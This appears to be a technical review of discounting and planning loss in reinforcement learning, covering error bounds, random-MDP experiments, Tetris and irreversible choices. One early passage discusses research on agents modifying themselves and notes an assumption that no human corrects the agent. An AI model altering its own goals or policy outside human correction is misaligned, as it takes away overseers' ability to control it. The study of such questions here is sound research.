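|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a factor of 0.98 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Its rewards are wrong by up to 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Its probabilities for the next step are wrong by up to 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
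| Its plans fall short of the best value by up to 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

The figure for wrong probabilities may be up to twice the true worst case. It is high because an error of 1% per step accumulates over a horizon of 100 steps. The last row bounds the average over possible outcomes. An unlikely enough event hardly affects that average, so after such an event the agent could lose everything much sooner.

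In a 2021 presentation, Tětek and colleagues blamed exponential discounting for the deterioration. A smaller discount factor speeds it up. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.1% of its maximum value can lose everything within 66 steps when γ is 0.9, and only after 688 steps when γ is 0.99. But a constant discount factor also protects the impatient agent, because its preferences between two later rewards do not change as the rewards come closer. The person in the earlier example who joined a gym and then did not exercise lacked this consistency. Someone like that who foresaw the change would want to modify themselves on joining, so that they would exercise later.

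### Whether the later loss matters

An agent's discount factor may reflect a real feature of its situation, such as a 10% chance at every step that somebody shuts it down. The agent is then right to give little weight to a loss far in the future, because it will probably not be running by then. Dewanto and Gallagher contrast such cases with "artificial" discounting, where the factor is part of the solution method, not the problem. Researchers may add it, for example, to keep an infinite sum finite or to make an algorithm converge.

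Tětek and colleagues think the artificial kind is more likely in the systems they have in mind, whose designers may discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Those designers would still care about what happens after hundreds of steps, even though the agent would give it almost no weight. For the same reason, the exact bound covers only agents that discount too much, although the method would also work for agents that discount too little.

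The results on self-modification also rest on the assumptions that the agent can adopt any policy at any time, that its rewards do not depend on whether it modifies itself, that a modification has no direct effect on the world, and that no human corrects the agent's goals or behavior. The agent is also assumed to be separate from its environment, which is a simplification for a program that runs on hardware it could damage or alter. Tětek and colleagues see their findings as a reason for more research on systems that people can correct.

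They studied the worst case because they wanted guarantees, which they consider highly desirable for powerful autonomous systems. They do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model limits the size of every error but makes no assumption about how often large errors occur, and in practice large errors may be rare.

Tětek and colleagues also calculated the average loss from two of the flaws when the errors are random. In their example, the average loss from errors in the rewards is a quarter of the worst case, and the average loss from errors in the probabilities is at least a sixteenth. Only the errors are random in these calculations, because they designed the environments so that errors would cause large losses. They give no average for impatience. An impatient agent makes no random errors, so an average would have to be taken over decision problems, and it would depend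 on how often taking an early reward causes a much larger and permanent loss.

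## Randomly generated problems, where short planning costs little or helps

Researchers generate decision problems at random to find the average loss from impatience. A typical problem has ten states and two actions. Each action can lead to any of a few randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and brings a random reward between 0 and 1. An impatient agent usually loses little in these problems. An agent that has to estimate the probabilities from a small sample often does better with a discount factor well below the evaluator's.

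### How much actions and states matter

*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies properties of rewards and transitions that keep the planning loss small when the agent knows its MDP exactly. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) restates two of these properties and a bound that combines them.

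The action variation measures how much the choice of action changes the next state. For two actions a and a′ in state s, one adds up the differences in probability over all next states,

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a′)|,

and takes the largest sum over all states and pairs of actions. Half of this number, α, is the largest share of probability that a change of action can shift to other states. It is 0 if actions never affect the next state and 1 if, in some state, two actions have no possible next state in common.

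The value-function variation, κ, is the difference in value between the best and worst states for an agent that follows its own optimal policy under γ. It is at most 1/(1−γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is

planning loss ≤ ακ(Γ−γ) / ((1−Γ)(1−Γ(1−α))).

The proof starts the agent's policy and the best policy for Γ in the same state. At each step they separate with probability at most α, so the probability that they have separated after k steps is at most 1 − (1−α)ᵏ. After they separate, their states differ in value to the agent by at most κ. As in the proof about stopping times, a policy's value under Γ is its value under γ plus a weighted sum of the values under γ of the states it reaches later, where the state after k steps has weight (Γ−γ)Γᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the weighted differences gives the bound.

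The table shows the bound for γ = 0.9 and Γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100.

| Largest shift in probability α | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 41 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 23 | 45 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

The bound is proportional to κ. α makes little difference until it is about as small as 1−Γ, because a patient evaluator cares about so many steps that even a slight influence on each adds up.

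For the asset that heavy use ruins in 50 steps on average, α is only 0.02. With γ = 0.95, κ equals the agent's value for the intact asset, which is 14.5. With Γ = 0.999, the bound on the loss is 677 and the actual loss is 452. The bias span H is 0 in this problem, so κ is a more useful warning of permanent damage than H.

Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by calculating α only over the states in which the two policies choose different actions, so α is 0 whenever the policies agree. They set Γ equal to the Blackwell threshold, above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the optimal policy, but their proof works for any Γ above γ. Finding these states requires knowing both policies, however, and anyone who knows both policies and the MDP can calculate the loss directly.

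### Small losses in random problems

Jiang, Singh and Tewari used random MDPs to check the qualitative behavior of their bounds. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 problems by the same method, with ten states, two actions and three possible next states for each action. The loss from planning with a smaller factor averaged at most about 4% of the attainable value, even with γ = 0.

The agent's actions have a large immediate effect in these problems. Two sets of three states, chosen at random from ten, share no state 29% of the time. In about 97% of the problems this happens in at least one of the ten states, which makes α equal to 1.

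However, an action's effect on where the agent is likely to be fades quickly. By a rough calculation, each further step removes about half of the remaining effect, leaving less than 1% after ten steps. The worst state is therefore only slightly worse than the best, so κ is small, and an agent that looks a few steps ahead can account for nearly all the effects of its choice.

The 4% figure probably understates the loss to a very patient evaluator. Lefebvre and Durand valued each policy at the problem's Blackwell threshold, where the last two policies to switch rank are nearly tied, so choosing the wrong one loses almost no value there, as in Boone's example.

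An earlier experiment by Jiang and colleagues doesn't have this difficulty because it used Γ = 0.99 for every problem. In a typical problem, the planning loss stayed below 5 for every γ from 0 to 0.99, although the agent also had to estimate the MDP from data. Policies in these problems are worth roughly 70 to 80, so the loss was at most about 7%.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that cannot distinguish all the states. They merged the ten states into eight, six, four, two or one group, and let the agent see only which group it was in. Averaging the rewards and transition probabilities within each group gives a smaller MDP. They proved that merging never increases the action variation.

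In the experiments, the Blackwell threshold and the loss from a small γ both tended to fall as the agent saw less. With a single group, γ = 0 is always optimal, because no action can take the agent to another group.

This result depends on giving every state in a group the same weight, whatever the agent does. If the intact asset is grouped with the ruined one, heavy use gives an average reward of 0.5 and careful use 0.25, so heavy use looks better under every discount factor. In the real problem, an agent that cannot see the asset's condition, but starts with it intact, still gets 452 more reward under Γ = 0.999 by always using it carefully. Lefebvre and Durand's theorem has a separate term for such losses, which they assume is small when they argue for short planning.

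They also trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to the readings of the pole and the cart. They trained ten programs for each of five discount factors and three levels of noise. Without noise, the largest factor, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, some smaller factors did better. With heavy noise, no program learned the task.

### Fewer policies that can be optimal

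An agent that plans with estimated probabilities may overfit, choosing a policy that suits chance patterns in its data instead of the real problem. Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage of a smaller γ by showing that it leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from.

When the states, actions and rewards are fixed, the set of policies that could be optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities depends on γ. If γ is 0 and no two actions in a state give the same reward, the set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ grows, every policy in the set stays in it. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least Aⁿ⁻² of the Aⁿ policies in a problem with n states and A actions, unless the agent can get the highest reward in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies.

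The set never loses a policy, because a policy that is optimal under 0.9 for one world's probabilities is also optimal under 0.99 for those of a slower world. In the slower world, the agent stays where it is on 10 of every 11 steps, on average, and otherwise moves as before. Every policy is then worth exactly ten times as much under 0.99 as it was under 0.9 in the original world, so the ranking of policies is unchanged.

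The lower limit for large γ comes from a world where actions have permanent consequences. For almost any policy, we can set the transitions so that each action it recommends leads to the state with the highest reward, and any other action leads to a worse state. The agent then stays forever in the state it reaches. A patient enough agent will follow the chosen policy, whatever immediate rewards it has to give up.

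The resulting bound on the planning loss adds a term for estimation error to the difference between the two effective horizons. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has observed each action in each state m times. Let N be the number of policies that can be optimal under γ. With a probability of at least 1−p,

planning loss ≤ (Γ−γ)/((1−Γ)(1−γ)) + (2/(1−γ)²) √( ln(2nAN/p) / (2m) ).

Raising γ reduces the first term and increases the second. More observations reduce the second term, so the bound then favors a larger γ.

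The number of policies has a limited effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With ten states, two actions and p = 0.05, going from one possible policy to all 1,024 multiplies the second term by 1.43, while raising γ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. So most of the growth in the bound comes from errors adding up over a longer horizon.

The bound is also too loose for choosing γ in practice. With 20 observations of each action and Γ = 0.99, it is lowest at γ = 0, where it guarantees only a loss of at most 99.8 out of 100. Its minimum doesn't reach an effective horizon of ten steps until there are about 11,000 observations of each action. Jiang and colleagues derived another bound for agents that must also estimate the rewards. It replaces N with a measure of how well the policies' values can fit random noise. This measure rose with γ in 10,000 random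 MDPs, but they did not prove that it always rises.

### Experiments with estimated models

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and five possible next states for each action. For each MDP they produced 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions), which gives an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. They planned in the model estimated from each data set, using eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting policies in the true model with Γ = 0.99.

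The best γ averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem. Planning with 0.99, the evaluator's own factor, caused a larger loss at every sample size.

*POMRL* reproduced this result in 2022 and then gave the planner some correct prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. The more weight the planner put on this knowledge, the smaller the loss and the larger the best γ, which is also the effect of having more data.

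Short planning can help even when the model is correct, if the planner can explore only part of it. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a method that simulates possible futures from the current state, on a problem with too many states for exact planning. An intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

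In practice the agent doesn't know which γ is best. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation: plan with part of the data, then evaluate the policy under Γ in a model estimated from the rest. With the data split into three parts, this came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size. They warn that a small evaluation sample can make the world look less random than it is, which may favor a short-sighted policy. If the data contain no example of a rare disaster, cross-validation cannot detect it.

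### Tetris and sporadic rewards

The Tetris program cleared five times as many lines with a discount factor of about 0.86 as with a factor of 1. It was given the rules of the game, and its errors came from using a simplified formula to estimate the value of each board position. Petrik and Scherrer offer two explanations for why the smaller factor helped.

One proposed explanation for the improvement, based on the standard error bounds for approximate planning, is not sufficient on its own. In these bounds, the effect of errors can grow like 1/(1−γ)³, where γ is the discount factor used for planning. With a true discount factor of Γ = 0.9 and an error of 1% of the maximum value at each round of planning, the total bound is lowest at a γ of about 0.77. Petrik and Scherrer show that the bounds greatly overstate the errors when γ is near 1, because the true error grows no faster than 1/(1−γ).

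Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sporadic. The board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four squares, so a player needs 2.5 pieces on average to clear a line. But errors in the formula can occur at every step, so a smaller γ removes more of the accumulated error than of the real reward.

The theorem based on this idea correctly predicts that lowering the discount factor can help, but its condition is very demanding. For Γ = 0.99, it predicts an improvement from lowering the factor by 0.1 or more if the loss from approximation is at least 40% of the value of clearing a line with every piece. No player can clear more than 0.4 lines per piece in the long run, so this amounts to losing almost everything a perfect player could earn. The program lost at least 80% of the attainable score with a factor of 1, but the theorem does not predict the best range, 0.84 to 0.88.

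Tetris also has an irreversible outcome, because the game ends when the pile reaches the top. A discount factor of 0.86 corresponds to an effective horizon of about seven pieces, while clearing 20,000 lines takes 50,000 pieces. Such a short horizon probably works because an untidy pile makes lines harder to clear well before it ends the game. In the asset example, heavy use has no such early effect, because the income stays at 1 until the asset fails.

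Sporadic rewards do not help if they are too far away. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes a lower discount factor as infeasible for tasks in which a program must reach a distant goal and gets few rewards on the way. With a factor of 0.86, a reward 2.5 steps away keeps 69% of its value, but one 100 steps away keeps less than a millionth.

### Discounting as regularization

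Regularization means restricting or simplifying what a program learns so that it relies less on accidents in the data. *AdaGamma* (2026) summarizes work from 2020 showing that, for several standard learning methods, lowering γ has the same effect as adding an explicit regularization term. Later work on learning from fixed data sets found that a lower γ also makes a program more pessimistic.

Planning with γ instead of the evaluator's larger factor Γ is pessimistic because γ equals Γ multiplied by γ/Γ, and γ/Γ acts as the probability that rewards continue after each step. An agent that plans with 0.9 instead of 0.99 behaves as if it used 0.99 but expected a 1 in 11 chance, after every step, that all rewards would stop. It assumes the same chance for actions it has tried thousands of times and for actions it has never tried.

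A single discount factor may therefore be too crude. In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) studied problems where part of the environment changes independently of the agent, such as allocating hospital beds during a pandemic. They first tested states arranged in a ring, with moves to neighboring states and some random shortcuts. The best γ fell as the agent's model of the independent part got worse and as that part's influence on rewards and transitions grew.

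The next experiment returned to the pole on a cart. The cart started in a safe zone in the middle, where the reward was 0.5 per step. A zone to the left or right gave a reward of 1.25, and any other position gave a penalty of 0.25. All the agents planned as if the high-reward zone would stay where it was. When it did, agents with a larger γ did better, because the higher reward made it worth crossing the penalty area. When the zone had a 90% chance of changing sides at every step, long-term planning could lead to what Lefebvre and Durand call "catastrophic performance", because it relied on the false assumption that the zone would stay put.

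A large γ can also make learning unstable. This happened in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where a program learned to adjust a search algorithm's settings while the algorithm ran, although larger discount factors made it easier to plan over the algorithm's long run.

### Why more data does not cure impatience

All these benefits depend on errors. Suppose an agent can pay 1 now for a permanent income of 0.02 per step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the income at 2 and buys it, while one with a factor of 0.9 values it at 0.2 and refuses. If the income is an accident of the data, the second agent avoids a loss of 1. If the income is real, that agent forgoes a net gain of 1, evaluated at Γ = 0.99. As the data improve, the false opportunities disappear and the real ones remain, so the advantage of a smaller factor shrinks.

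In other problems a smaller discount factor gives no advantage, however little data there is. One example is the asset that heavy use ruins in 50 steps on average, when the agent knows the rewards and knows that ruin is permanent. The agent estimates the chance of ruin from records of heavy use on similar assets, and uses its own asset heavily if its discount rate is above that estimate. So given the same records, an agent with a larger discount factor is at least as careful. The table gives the chance that each agent chooses heavy use, which loses 452 under Γ = 0.999.

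| Steps of heavy use in the records | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91% | 60% | 60% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 6.5% | 0.004% |

With 25 steps, the records have a 60% chance of containing no failure, in which case every agent chooses heavy use. With 500 steps, the patient agents nearly always learn that heavy use is a mistake. The agent with γ = 0.95 becomes more likely to choose heavy use, because that policy is optimal under its own discount factor and it learns this more reliably from better data.

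### Tests that would include irreversible choices

The random problems described above almost never contain a choice like this one. Each action can lead to several states scattered across the problem, so the agent soon returns to good states by chance. The experiments also measure only planning loss and include no default policy for comparison, so they cannot show how often planning with a smaller discount factor does harm.

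The method could be changed slightly to add permanent consequences. One could divide the states into two groups, with lower rewards in the second, and give some actions in the first group a small chance of moving the agent permanently to the second. Suppose careful actions give a reward of 0.6 per step, risky ones give 0.7 but have a 1% chance of moving the agent, and the second group gives 0.3. An agent with a discount factor below 0.971 always chooses the risky actions. Under an evaluation factor of Γ = 0.99, it loses 9.9 of an attainable 60, or 17%. Under Γ = 0.999, it loses 264 of 600, or 44%. Because the loss depends on Γ, a test should also try several evaluation factors.

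Researchers can also design problems in which the best choice depends on γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses small "fork" problems in which an agent picks one of two branches. In one, the agent goes left if γ is below 0.5 and right if it is above. In another, it goes left when γ is very small or very large and right in between, the same kind of double reversal as in Samuelson's example. Combining such forks with small data sets would show how much a lower γ helps by avoiding errors and how much it hurts by leading the agent down the wrong branch.
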